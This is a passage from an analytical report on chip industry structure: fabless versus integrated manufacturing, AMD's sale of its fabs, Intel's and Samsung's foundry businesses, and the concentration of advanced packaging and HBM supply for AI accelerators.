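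Modularity and transaction costs are hard to tell apart in practice because a complete interface also makes contracts easier to write. Both sides can check whether a layout obeyed the rules and whether the wafers met the specification. The two explanations differ when the interface is complete but only one foundry can make the chip. The engineers then have no technical reason to share an employer, but the designer is still open to hold-up. A company designing a leading-edge accelerator today is close to this position.

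### What the tests found

Monteverde (1995), in *Technical Dialog as an Incentive for Vertical Integration in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied what happens when the interface is incomplete. Some products require design and process engineers to talk often about unforeseen problems, which Monteverde called "unstructured technical dialog". This is easier within one company than between two that have to protect their secrets and may dispute bills. Monteverde therefore expected firms to do without a fab only if their products needed little such dialog. Evidence from a set of relatively young chip firms supported this, even after controls for rival explanations.

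Young firms suit such a test, since an old firm may own a fab only because it started before foundries existed. But the causation could also run the other way, because a founder who cannot afford a fab may choose products that need little communication between designers and process engineers. Monteverde's test also measures how firms organised themselves, which may not have been the best choice for them.

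Macher (2006), in *Technological Development and the Boundaries of the Firm*, examined performance instead, comparing how well integrated and specialised manufacturers solved problems in developing their technology. Foss (2006), in a post of the same title, points out that Macher's unit of analysis was the problem, whereas earlier work had used the transaction. Macher found that integrated firms did better on complex, ill-structured problems and specialised firms on simple, well-structured ones. A problem is well structured if engineers know which variables matter and can adjust them one at a time, and ill structured if each change upsets something else in a way they cannot predict. Macher also found that economies of scale and scope affected performance.

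A simple reading of Macher's result fits the 1990s fairly well but not the 2020s. It implies that integrated firms should lead at the frontier, where the problems are hardest, and that foundries should follow once the problems are better understood. In the 2020s, however, TSMC, a foundry, makes the great majority of the most advanced chips. Its scale may have outweighed the disadvantage of not being integrated, or years of work with the same customers may have given it much of what an integrated firm gets from its own designers. Macher also compared kinds of manufacturer, so the result is little help in judging whether a chip designer would do better with a fab.

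Kapoor (2013), in *Persistence of Integration in the Face of Specialization*, used detailed firm-level data to study how integrated chip manufacturers had adapted to the rise of specialised competitors. Those that stayed integrated emphasised systemic innovations more, which require changes at several stages of production at once. They also did more business with specialised firms, buying from some and selling to others. The industry calls an integrated manufacturer that outsources part of its production to foundries "fab-lite".

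Kapoor suggests that these two changes may make up for the disadvantages of staying integrated. That is plausible, but the study describes firms that stayed integrated, and firms that failed may have made the same changes. The finding about trade with specialised firms is more useful here because it means a company can own a fab and also use a foundry, making the chips that benefit from close cooperation itself and sending out the rest.

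Helfat and Campo-Rembado offer a reason to keep a fab even while it loses money. *Integrative Capabilities, Vertical Integration, and Innovation Over Successive Technology Lifecycles* is a theoretical analysis of industries in which systemic innovations arrive one after another. Suppose integration costs a company an extra $1 billion a year, and an innovation worth $10 billion to a firm that can change design and manufacturing together arrives every eight years. Ignoring interest, the company gains $2 billion by staying integrated. If it splits up, it saves the $8 billion but has to rebuild its skills before the next innovation, and rebuilding them may be slow and expensive. A manager can use this argument to defend almost any loss-making fab, but it holds only if the innovation arrives and the company is still good enough to exploit it.

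### Which model is more efficient?

Qiao and Lu tried to measure the efficiency of the two models directly, using 5,136 observations, each covering one company in one year. They treated employees, the cost of goods sold, and spending on research and on sales as inputs that managers can adjust, and fixed assets such as fabs as given in the short run. The outputs were revenue and shareholders' equity. A company scores zero if no comparable company gets more from the same resources, and a higher score means lower efficiency.

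| Type of company | Observations | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabless | 3,017 | 0.073 | 0.258 |
| Integrated | 1,063 | 0.043 | 0.131 |
| Foundries, packaging and testing firms | 1,056 | 0.036 | 0.142 |

Qiao and Lu conclude that companies with heavy capital investment operate more efficiently on average than fabless firms, but their scores do not fully support this. Statistical tests led them to compare each company only with others of its own type, so a fabless firm's score shows how far it lags behind the best fabless firms. A high average therefore means that fabless firms differ greatly from one another, as one would expect in a business that is cheap to enter and has many weak competitors. A few very poor performers also raise the fabless average, since the worst fabless score is above 19 and the worst integrated score is about 2. The fabless group is also almost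 three times as large, so each firm in it has more chances to be outperformed by another.

Shareholders' equity is also an awkward measure of a fabless firm's output because it includes factories at their recorded value but leaves out most of what a design team knows. Pellens and Della Malva (2018), in *Corporate science, firm value, and vertical specialization*, found that American fabless firms that contributed to science had higher market values, while manufacturers got no such premium. Qiao and Lu used equity because market value data were missing for many companies.

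Different methods give different answers even with the same 470 companies. Qiao and Zhao (2022), in *Tradeoffs between economies of scale and specialization in efficiency*, also found integrated manufacturers more efficient than small fabless firms and attributed this to economies of scale. But a calculation that treats fixed assets as an outside condition rather than an input suggests that specialisation improves efficiency and reduces the effect of business cycles. Because the ranking depends so much on how the researcher handles the cost of the fab, these figures are a weak basis for calling either model better.

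These results are an even weaker guide to AI accelerators. The data stop in 2018, and in half the observations the company's revenue was below about $162 million, so most firms in the sample had little in common with today's NVIDIA. Qiao and Lu suspect that the manufacturers' advantage came more from subsidies and mergers than from better management, and they recommend shifting subsidies towards fabless firms.

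### Why memory makers kept their fabs

Memory is the clearest case for integration. A memory chip consists mostly of one tiny cell repeated billions of times. In DRAM, the type of memory in HBM stacks, each cell has a transistor and a capacitor, which stores a bit as electric charge. To shrink the cell, engineers have to find a new shape for the capacitor and a way to etch and fill it, so designing the cell and developing the process are nearly the same job. A fabless company could contribute little design work that the manufacturer had not already done.

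A memory maker also needs other companies' orders less. Industry standards fix how a memory chip connects and behaves, so one design can sell to very many buyers and fill a fab by itself. Pooling orders from several memory designers would not steady demand much, because they sell nearly the same product and their sales rise and fall together, as they did in the boom of 2017–18 and the slump of 2019. Since buyers can compare standard chips on price, a fabless supplier would also find it hard to charge enough to cover a foundry's mark-up.

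Memory's well-defined interface is between the finished memory chip and the processor, which is why NVIDIA can buy HBM from three companies.

Production of one part of the HBM stack has begun to move to foundries. The bottom chip, called the base die, mainly holds control circuits, which are ordinary logic and suit a foundry's process. SK Hynix announced in 2024 that it would use TSMC's logic process for the base die of HBM4, the generation of memory in Rubin, but it still makes the memory cells in its own fabs. This split between logic and memory is good evidence that memory makers integrate because of how memory cells work, and not just out of habit.

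### Does advanced packaging weaken the case for separation?

When a chip sat in its own case on a circuit board, its designer could largely ignore how the neighbouring chips were made. In an accelerator package, heat from the processor reaches the memory beside it. The materials also expand by different amounts as they warm up, which can bend the package and break connections. The designer, the foundry and the memory maker have to solve these problems together. Monteverde would expect firms to integrate under these conditions, and Macher found that integrated manufacturers did better under them.

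Packaging also makes contracts harder to write. By Epoch AI's cost estimate for NVIDIA's B200, a packaging company that accepted full responsibility for a ruined module could have to pay for memory and processor dies worth more than three times its fee. If the company accepts no responsibility, the designer bears losses from work it does not control. When a finished package fails, it may also be unclear whether the memory, the processor or the assembly was at fault.

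Macher and Mowery (2004), in *Vertical Specialization and Industry Structure in High Technology Industries*, found that chemical companies were bringing stages of production back together after decades of specialisation, while chip and computer companies were still separating them. They attributed this difference to technology, markets and business strategy, so a change in chip technology could plausibly lead chip companies to reintegrate too.

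However, people have predicted this reversal in chips before. In April 2012 Mark Bohr, a senior engineer at Intel, said that the fabless-foundry model was "collapsing". Jones, a chip industry consultant, replied in the trade press with *The fabless-foundry model will survive (at least through 14-nm)* (2012). He acknowledged that too many 28nm chips were missing their speed and power targets, because tiny variations in manufacturing had become large enough to affect how circuits behaved. Such a gap in the interface between design and manufacturing should favour integrated firms. But foundries and their customers overcame the problem, and the model has lasted beyond the 14nm generation in Jones's forecast, since Rubin uses a 3nm process.

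*Design complexity, vertical disintegration and knowledge organization in the semiconductor industry* (Dibiaggio, 2007) compares two similar development projects that combined specialist knowledge in different ways. Separate firms combined their knowledge well, provided that they had a long-term relationship. Two projects are too few to establish a general rule, but the condition makes sense. Engineers who expect to work together on future chips have a reason to share information that no contract requires them to share, and each company has more to lose by exploiting the other.

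Samsung is a good test of the argument for integration because it makes processors and HBM and does advanced packaging, so it can produce almost the whole accelerator within one company. If packaging strongly favoured integrated firms, Samsung ought to be a leading supplier of accelerators, yet NVIDIA leads with processors made by TSMC and memory from three other companies. This is only one case, and NVIDIA also benefits from its software and customers. But it suggests that any advantage from combining these stages has so far been too small to overcome Samsung's other weaknesses.

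Companies are also trying to standardize the interface. HBM already follows an industry standard, and in 2022 Intel, AMD, TSMC, Samsung and others launched UCIe, an open standard for connecting dies within a package. A standard connection reduces how much engineers have to negotiate for each new product, but companies still have to agree on who pays for a ruined module and find a way to remove the heat.

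Most of the integration so far has been between stages of manufacturing. TSMC now does much of the advanced packaging for the accelerators whose processors it makes, work that a chip designer might once have given to a separate packaging company. One company then manages both the fab and the assembly line, while the designer remains separate. Monteverde, Macher and Kapoor all published before large accelerator packages became common, so their results can only suggest how far this integration will go. On present evidence, packaging is a reason for a designer to work very closely with its foundry, but not a strong reason to own one.

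Close cooperation is easier for some designers than for others. NVIDIA can offer TSMC large orders, continuing over many future generations of chips, in return for TSMC engineers' time. A start-up with one design and an uncertain second order has much less to offer, even if it can pay the same price per wafer.

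## AMD, Intel and Samsung: selling, keeping and sharing the factories

In 2008 AMD, Intel and Samsung all designed chips and made them in their own fabs. AMD sold its fabs the next year. Intel kept its fabs and later offered to make other companies' designs in them. Samsung was already making chips for other companies, including some of its competitors. Comparing the three helps to show how much a chip company gains or loses by owning a fab, although the companies also differed in size, products and luck.

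### AMD pays to leave its own factories

AMD's founder, Jerry Sanders, liked to say that real men have fabs. By 2008 the company could no longer afford them. It had bought the graphics company ATI for $5.4 billion in 2006, largely with borrowed money, and it lost more than $3 billion in each of the next two years on annual sales of about $6 billion. SemiWiki lists AMD and Texas Instruments among the integrated firms for which fabs had become too expensive.

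In March 2009 AMD moved its fabs into a new company, GlobalFoundries, and sold control of it to an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The buyer paid AMD $700 million and put $1.4 billion into GlobalFoundries, which took over more than $1 billion of AMD's debt. Intel objected that the deal broke the licence under which AMD makes processors compatible with Intel's. In a wider settlement that November, Intel dropped the objection and paid AMD $1.25 billion.

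GlobalFoundries began with AMD as its one large customer and needed to keep it, so AMD signed a wafer supply agreement that committed it to buying nearly all its processors from its former fabs. AMD still depended on factories it no longer owned, and it had to pay whenever it wanted to buy less or use another manufacturer.

| Date | What AMD obtained | What it gave GlobalFoundries or its owner |
|---|---|---|
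| March 2012 | Permission to have some 28nm processors made elsewhere | $425 million in cash and its remaining shares in GlobalFoundries, valued at $278 million |
| December 2012 | A cut in that quarter's orders from $500 million to $115 million | $320 million |
| August 2016 | More freedom to use other foundries until 2020 | $100 million in cash and share warrants valued at $235 million |

These concessions cost AMD about $1.36 billion, roughly its whole 2012 research budget. The December 2012 deal was especially poor value because AMD paid 83 cents for each dollar's worth of wafers it did not take.

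GlobalFoundries also had trouble keeping up technically. Low yields at 32nm left AMD short of chips in 2011, and in 2014 GlobalFoundries gave up its own 14nm process and licensed Samsung's. In August 2018 it stopped work on 7nm because it did not expect enough customers to recover the cost. Its revenue that year was about $6 billion, while TSMC spent more than $10 billion on buildings and machines.

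AMD announced the same day that TSMC would make its 7nm chips. Its engineers had already taped out several there. A new agreement in January 2019 let AMD buy chips at 7nm and below from anyone without paying GlobalFoundries a fee, though it still had to buy older kinds of wafer from GlobalFoundries. AMD used those wafers in processors built from several dies. TSMC made the computing cores at 7nm, and GlobalFoundries made the input and output circuits, which gain little from smaller transistors, at 12nm or 14nm. AMD's share of server processors rose from under 1% in 2017 to about a quarter by the end of 2024.

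The move also changed AMD's accelerators. GlobalFoundries made the MI25 of 2017 on its 14nm process, and TSMC made the MI60 of late 2018 at 7nm. The MI60's die had 13.2 billion transistors, up from 12.5 billion, on about two-thirds of the area. NVIDIA did not have a 7nm data-centre GPU until May 2020, so AMD was a generation ahead in manufacturing for about 18 months. AMD still sold few accelerators, because most AI software ran on NVIDIA's chips.

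AMD's accelerator business became substantial only with the MI300X, which came out in December 2023. It stacks eight 5nm computing dies on four 6nm base dies and surrounds them with 192 gigabytes of HBM. GlobalFoundries could not have made the computing dies. AMD sold more than $5 billion of data-centre GPUs in 2024. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD accelerators over several years, in return for warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares. AMD designed the first of these accelerators, the MI450, for TSMC's 2nm process, again a generation ahead of NVIDIA's.

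Selling the fabs probably saved AMD from bankruptcy but did little for its products for most of a decade. They improved once AMD could use TSMC freely. AMD and NVIDIA now buy from the same foundry, and NVIDIA orders far more.

### Intel's lead and how it lost it

For decades Intel was the best example of why a chip company might own a fab. Its process engineers had to satisfy only Intel's own designers, so the two groups could settle trade-offs between themselves, while a foundry has to settle them for hundreds of customers at once. From about 2007 Intel alternated between moving an existing processor design to a new process and putting a new design on a process it had already mastered, so engineers rarely had to debug a new design and a new process at the same time.

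Intel was the first to sell chips with several important changes to the transistor. In 2007 it began using a material that leaks less current for the insulating layer under the gate, the part that controls the current. In 2012 it began selling chips whose transistors had a raised fin of silicon instead of a flat channel, so they could be switched off more completely. TSMC brought each change into volume production three or four years after Intel. An AMD processor made with older transistors could have as good an architecture as Intel's and still run slower or use more power.

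Intel ran into trouble with its 10nm process, which it had expected to have in products in 2016. Its engineers tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into a given area as at 14nm, a bigger step than usual. Their lithography machines had to print some layers in several passes, and each extra pass increased the risk of misaligning the pattern. Yields stayed too low, so Intel delayed volume production to 2017 and then to 2019, and its 10nm server processors arrived only in 2021. TSMC's 7nm process, which was about as dense, had entered volume production in 2018.

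Intel's designers had new processor cores ready, but had designed them for a manufacturing process that did not work, so the company sold variations on its 2015 design for about five years. Engineers then redesigned one of the newer cores for the old 14nm process. The redesigned core was so much larger that Intel's top desktop processor of 2021 had eight cores, two fewer than the model it replaced. A fabless firm whose foundry was late would also have had to redesign its chips, but it could have started looking for another supplier years earlier.

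The delays also affected Intel's accelerators. Argonne National Laboratory was to receive a supercomputer called Aurora in 2018, built around a 10nm Intel chip for highly parallel work. Intel cancelled that chip in 2017 and offered a later GPU, Ponte Vecchio, instead, planning to make its main dies on Intel's 7nm process. When that process was also delayed, Intel had TSMC make the dies, and it did not finish installing Aurora's processors until 2023.

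### Gaudi, an Intel accelerator from TSMC

In December 2019 Intel paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, an Israeli start-up whose Gaudi accelerators TSMC already made. Intel kept production at TSMC, which made Gaudi 2 on its 7nm process and Gaudi 3, launched in 2024, on its 5nm process. NVIDIA's H100, which Gaudi 3 was meant to compete with, used a variant of the same 5nm technology.

Intel's fabs therefore cannot explain Gaudi's weak sales. Intel missed its target of $500 million in Gaudi sales for 2024, while NVIDIA's data-centre business took in about $115 billion in roughly the same year. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, blamed software that was hard to use and the change from one Gaudi generation to the next. Customers also had reason to doubt that Intel would keep to a product line. It had already dropped the accelerators of Nervana, another start-up it had bought, and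 in January 2025 it decided not to sell Falcon Shores, the planned successor to Gaudi 3.

Intel's fabs may have done indirect harm by taking money and managers' attention that its accelerators needed. But Gaudi's record is fairly strong evidence that access to TSMC's process is not enough to compete with NVIDIA.

### Opening the fabs to other companies

Intel took a few outside orders in the 2010s, then largely gave up. Gelsinger tried again in March 2021, announcing a foundry business and $20 billion for two new fabs in Arizona. Each new process cost more to develop, and Intel no longer sold enough of its own processors to pay for it comfortably. Outside customers would share the cost and give Intel's engineers more wafers to learn from.

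Intel's manufacturing arm lost $7 billion in 2023 and about $13 billion in 2024, and Gelsinger left that December. His successor, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors in July 2025 that Intel might pause or abandon 14A, its next major process, if it could not find a significant outside customer.

Outside money arrived within weeks. Particle News' *intel returns to profit as cost cuts and new backers lift q3* lists $8.9 billion from the US government for about 10% of the company, $5 billion from NVIDIA and $2 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. The government's money came from grants that Intel had won under earlier programmes but not yet received. The government also got the right to buy another 5% cheaply if Intel ever stopped owning at least 51% of its foundry business, so selling the fabs as AMD did would now cost Intel's other shareholders a lot.

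When NVIDIA invested in Intel, the two companies also agreed to develop products together, with Intel designing processors to work with NVIDIA's GPUs. The agreement did not commit NVIDIA to having Intel manufacture any chips for it.

The cash let Intel restart projects. *Intel reassigns global fabs, eyes early 14A and EMIB-T AI wins* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said that Intel had since relaunched its manufacturing sites around the world. Intel needed them because it had run out of capacity after cancelling fabs in three countries, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026).

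### Where Intel's foundry stands in December 2026

Intel's newest process in volume production is 18A, nominally 1.8nm. Intel (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that it had launched its first server processor on 18A. It also reported that an improved version, 18A-P, had entered risk production, in which a manufacturer makes small batches to prove that a process works.

On 18 November Tan announced the first outside customer for the 18A family. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, reports that the customer will use 18A-P and that Intel has not disclosed the customer's name or the size of the order. Whether this customer is the first is debatable, because the Japanese chip designer Socionext said in August that it would develop chips on 18A-P. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, notes that Intel has not explained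 how the new deal differs from Socionext's.

Tan also put the yield of 18A at 70%, without saying what he was measuring. This is progress, since a year earlier Intel's managers had not expected acceptable yields before 2027, but its value to an accelerator designer depends on the size of the die. If 70% of one-square-centimetre dies work, about the size of the main die in a laptop processor, then a simple model of random defects implies that only 0.7⁸, or about 6%, of eight-square-centimetre dies would be flawless. Spare circuits would make many of the others usable. If Tan meant 70% of very large dies, 18A would already be excellent, but he more likely meant smaller ones, because Intel mostly uses the process for its own chips, whose dies are smaller.

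Nearly all the foundry's revenue still comes from Intel. Blackwood (2026), in *Intel's Q3'26 financial results*, reports third-quarter foundry revenue of $6.7 billion and sales between Intel's own divisions of $6.3 billion, which are subtracted from the company total. If the foundry made all of those internal sales, outside customers paid it about $400 million, or 6% of its revenue. They could have paid somewhat more, because other divisions may have made some of the internal sales.

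Intel's foundry lost $1.9 billion in the quarter, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026). A year earlier it lost about $2.3 billion on much lower revenue, so its loss per dollar of revenue fell from about 54 cents to 28. Some caution is warranted because Intel sets the prices its divisions charge each other.

Intel no longer makes going ahead with its 14A process conditional on winning a customer. In July it committed to volume production in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028 as its sales rise*). In October it released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit, which lets outside designers do serious work on chips for the process before the final version. The investment bank Piper Sandler named eight companies that were evaluating 14A, according to TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia,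 and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026), though an evaluation can involve just a few engineers and a test chip. Blackwood found no new high-volume 14A customer in the October results, and Intel still lists its efforts to win such customers among its risks. Intel also has a part in Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a new chip factory.

### EMIB, a way in through packaging

Intel has made faster progress with advanced packaging, which it adopted between 2017 and 2019, before any other large chipmaker (Shilov, 2026, *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps*). Its main packaging technology for accelerators is EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), which has small silicon bridges inside the substrate only where two dies meet, instead of the wide layer of wiring in CoWoS. Using less silicon makes the package cheaper and easier to enlarge.

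A newer version, EMIB-T, has vertical connections through each bridge, so power can reach the chips from directly below, which gives fast memory the steady supply it needs. Intel has started making the first batches of an EMIB-T package about 120 millimetres on each side, compared with about 80 for the previous class, giving it 2.25 times the area. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) reports that the dies in it can cover nine times the area a lithography machine exposes at once, and that Intel has validated HBM from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for packages of this class. A customer can therefore choose its memory supplier by price and availability, at least until it has fixed the layout.

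The first EMIB-T customer, which Intel has not named, has taped out its design, and Intel plans to increase production in 2027. Bending from heat is harder to prevent in a package this large. Intel has not published the share of packages that work, but one of its executives told reporters that substrate yield was ahead of the year-end target, according to 권 (2026), in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*, a Korean account of the December briefing. Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion over two years on equipment for its packaging site in Penang, Malaysia.

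Intel's packaging and foundry customers include Amazon's cloud division, Cisco and Microsoft. In November Microsoft became the first company to announce that it would use Intel's EMIB packaging for chips it designs for its own data centres. TSMC made and packaged Microsoft's earlier Maia 100 and Maia 200 accelerators and makes the computing dies of the Maia 300 on a 2nm process, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026). Microsoft has not said which future chip will use EMIB or how many it will order.

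For a designer new to Intel, packaging is easier to buy than wafers. The designer can keep making its processor dies at TSMC, where it knows the process, and send them to Intel for assembly. It has to plan the edges of each die around Intel's bridges, but it does not have to redraw the whole chip. It also avoids waiting for CoWoS, TSMC's own packaging. When analysts asked TSMC's chief executive in July about competition from Intel's EMIB packaging, he described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). EMIB does not help a designer that cannot get enough wafers from TSMC.

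### Samsung makes chips for its competitors

Samsung makes memory, designs processors, runs a foundry and sells phones, so its outside foundry customers often compete with another part of the company. Apple was the most important of these customers. Samsung made the main processor of every iPhone from 2007 to 2013, including three generations after Apple sued it in 2011 for copying the iPhone's design. Apple moved to TSMC in 2014 and split the 2015 processor between the two foundries. It has used only TSMC for later iPhones.

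Qualcomm, whose phone processors compete with Samsung's own, had Samsung make its top models from 2016 to 2018. It switched to TSMC for two years, went back to Samsung in 2021 and returned to TSMC in 2022. The last switch allows the foundries to be compared fairly directly, because Qualcomm had both make nearly the same design. Qualcomm said the TSMC version could run about 10% faster and that the version's processor and graphics cores used up to 30% less power.

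Samsung's own phone division faced a similar choice. It had planned to make its own chip on Samsung's 3nm process, but after the press reported low yields on that process, it used Qualcomm processors made by TSMC in every Galaxy S25 it sold in early 2025. Samsung had announced 3nm production in 2022, ahead of TSMC, but starting first helped little without good yields.

Samsung does not publish its foundry's profit separately. Analysts estimated that the foundry and the processor design unit together lost several trillion won, or a few billion dollars, in 2024. TrendForce put Samsung's share of the foundry market at 6.8% in the third quarter of 2025, on revenue of about $3.2 billion, which placed it second to TSMC at 71%.

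In July 2025 Samsung disclosed the foundry's biggest known order, a $16.5 billion contract running to the end of 2033. Elon Musk identified the customer as Tesla and the product as AI6, a chip for cars, robots and training AI models, which Samsung is to make at its new fab in Taylor, Texas. Musk called the $16.5 billion a minimum. Spread evenly, it comes to about $2 billion a year, around 15% of the foundry's revenue at its 2025 rate. The order gave Samsung a reason to finish the Taylor fab, where it had slowed work because it lacked customers.

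Tesla has also kept TSMC as a supplier. Musk said that both foundries would make AI5, the chip before AI6, in slightly different versions because each translates a design into a physical layout in its own way. Few companies want to pay for two layouts of the same chip, but doing so gives Tesla a second supplier and therefore some bargaining power.

Samsung makes accelerators for several other designers. It made the first Kunlun chip for the Chinese internet company Baidu in 2020, and it makes chips for Rebellions, a South Korean start-up that also uses Samsung's HBM. NVIDIA has Samsung make its Groq 3 chip but uses TSMC for its main GPUs. Samsung's foundry has never made a leading accelerator for training large models. Samsung also failed to sell an accelerator of its own. It announced Mach-1 with the Korean internet company Naver in 2024, but the two companies parted before a product came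 out.

### Do customers avoid a foundry that competes with them?

Morris Chang built TSMC on the belief that chip designers prefer a manufacturer that doesn't compete with them, and its promise never to sell its own chips is still a selling point. The behavior of Samsung's customers is evidence against a strong version of that belief. Apple kept using Samsung's factories for years while suing the company. Qualcomm left, returned and left again as the quality of Samsung's process changed, while the rivalry between the two companies stayed much the same. NVIDIA also used Samsung for its gaming GPUs in 2020 and went back to TSMC for the next generation.

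Unlike Intel and Samsung, GlobalFoundries sold no chips of its own, so it did not compete with its customers. It still needed a working process to keep their business. It failed at 7nm, and AMD, its former parent, paid large sums for the right to buy from other foundries.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. When two foundries are nearly equal, a designer will prefer the one with no products of its own, and the other may have to offer a lower price or a better process to compensate. Intel has reason to worry about this. Tan said in October that Intel's "immediate priority" was more supply of Xeon, its server processor (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record But Falls Short*). That is sensible for Intel, but an outside customer that needs wafers from the same fabs will want a firm supply contract.

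Intel's named customers fit the weaker version. Amazon and Microsoft buy many of Intel's processors and compete with it only indirectly, through chips for their own data centres. Microsoft's EMIB deal also guarantees it several years of Xeon supply, which may be a large part of why it made the deal. AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, all of which were on Piper Sandler's list for 14A, have more reason to be cautious. A large processor order from AMD, Intel's most direct competitor, would come close to settling the question.

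### Is integration itself the handicap?

Intel fell behind because of poor execution. Its engineers chose too ambitious a target for the 10nm process and took too long to retreat from it. Integration alone cannot explain the fall, because Intel was also integrated throughout its years in the lead. Intel didn't lack money either. In 2018, in the middle of the 10nm delays, it spent about $15 billion on plant and equipment, roughly 50% more than TSMC. A foundry could have made the same mistake, and GlobalFoundries and Samsung's foundry both missed targets of their own.

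Integration made Intel's process failure more damaging. When a foundry has manufacturing problems, its customers can leave, as Qualcomm did, and the foundry bears most of the damage. Intel's failure hurt its processors, its servers and Aurora at once. Having captive customers may also have let the fabs' problems last longer, though nobody can test that directly.

AMD's history suggests that separating design from manufacturing helps when the designer is free to change suppliers and has a very good one to change to. This is a narrower lesson than the one often drawn from it, that separation works. AMD owned no fabs from 2009, but it still had the drawbacks of integration until its agreement with GlobalFoundries loosened. If TSMC had also failed at 7nm, going fabless would have done AMD little good.

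Scale explains the later years better than the original mistake does. TSMC made processors for hundreds of millions of phones a year on its newest processes, and its engineers found defects sooner because they had more wafers to examine. Better yields then attracted more customers. By 2025 TSMC's foundry revenue was ten times Samsung's, and Intel's outside revenue was too small to matter much. A designer who gives a large, expensive accelerator to a smaller foundry risks losing a year to poor yields, so most designers stay with TSMC. Samsung and Intel therefore get less of the practice they need to improve their yields.

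Tesla, Microsoft and the US government have each committed orders or money to breaking that circle. Each has a reason beyond the price of the next chip to want a second supplier. A smaller accelerator designer might want one just as much, but it would have to pay for a second physical design, and it seldom orders enough chips to make either foundry wait for it.

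## TSMC and the memory makers: how scarce capacity is divided

A designer of AI accelerators needs wafers, packaging and memory in matching amounts. A designer with enough wafers for 100,000 chips, packaging for 80,000 and memory for 60,000 can ship only 60,000. All three were in short supply in 2026, and very few companies sell any of them.

### How concentrated each step is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the sellers' market shares in percent. A market with one seller has an index of 10,000 (100²), and a market with four equal sellers has an index of 2,500 (4 × 25²). Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

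In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) collected figures for each step in the supply of AI. The table shows the steps that matter most to an accelerator designer. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) lithography machines print the finest patterns.

| Step | Who supplies it | HHI | Equivalent number of equal sellers | Age of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 | 2025 |
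| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms, nearly 100% | 4,174 | 2.4 | 2025 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 | 2025 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1 | ASML is still the only maker |
| Making leading-edge processors | Factories in Taiwan, 92% | none given | none given | From a 2021 study |

Akimitsu dates all the market figures to 2025, but the 92% for Taiwan comes from a study published in 2021. That study predates chip production at TSMC's Arizona site and on Intel's 18A process, so Taiwan's share is probably lower today. It also counts factories by country, not by owner. TrendForce estimates TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 71%, which alone puts the index for all foundry work above 5,000.

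The HBM score corresponds to market shares of 57% for SK Hynix and 22% and 21% for the other two firms. Those shares can change within a few quarters, because each new generation of memory gives the other two a chance to catch up.

TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging depends on how one defines the market. CoWoS is a TSMC product name, so TSMC will dominate any market defined by it. A broader definition that included the simpler advanced packaging in phones would give TSMC a much smaller share. The narrow definition is more useful here because designers of large accelerators could not have used phone packaging and had few proven alternatives to CoWoS in 2025.

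### How CoWoS became a bottleneck

TSMC started work on CoWoS after Morris Chang returned as chief executive in 2009 and brought his former head of research, Chiang Shang-yi, out of retirement. Chiang thought that as transistors became harder to shrink, designers would want to place chips closer together to gain speed. Chang gave him about 400 engineers and $100 million.

The first CoWoS product was a programmable chip that Xilinx launched in 2011, with four dies side by side on a layer of silicon wiring. Xilinx used four dies because a single die that large would have had a very poor yield. For several years TSMC had hardly any other customers for CoWoS, because it cost far too much for phones. TSMC developed a cheaper method without the silicon layer, and Apple adopted it for its 2016 iPhone processor. That year NVIDIA used CoWoS to connect its P100 GPU to HBM, and most large accelerators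 since then have been built the same way.

TSMC had therefore built its packaging lines for a small market when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and orders for accelerators jumped. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company could meet about 80% of demand for CoWoS and expected the shortage to ease within a year and a half. The shortage lasted longer than that. In July 2026 his successor, C. C. Wei, told analysts on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

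The shortage has lasted even though capacity has grown very quickly. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so all the figures are estimates. Analysts put it at roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and around 75,000 two years later. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report, gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes the 200,000 figure to "market chatter". These numbers agree fairly well, though they may all come from the same few suppliers of packaging equipment.

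Growth in wafer capacity also overstates growth in accelerator output, because packages keep getting bigger. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 14 packages of Rubin's size, so 130,000 wafers a month would be enough for 1.8 million packages before losses. Analysts estimate that a wafer of the same size held about 29 packages for NVIDIA's H100 of 2022.

TSMC is now developing packages that cover 14 times the area a lithography machine can expose at once. If such a package were square, it would measure about 110 millimetres a side. Only three would fit on a wafer, and nearly half the silicon would be wasted. TSMC is also working on a version that uses rectangular panels instead of wafers, which Wei expected to take about another year to develop.

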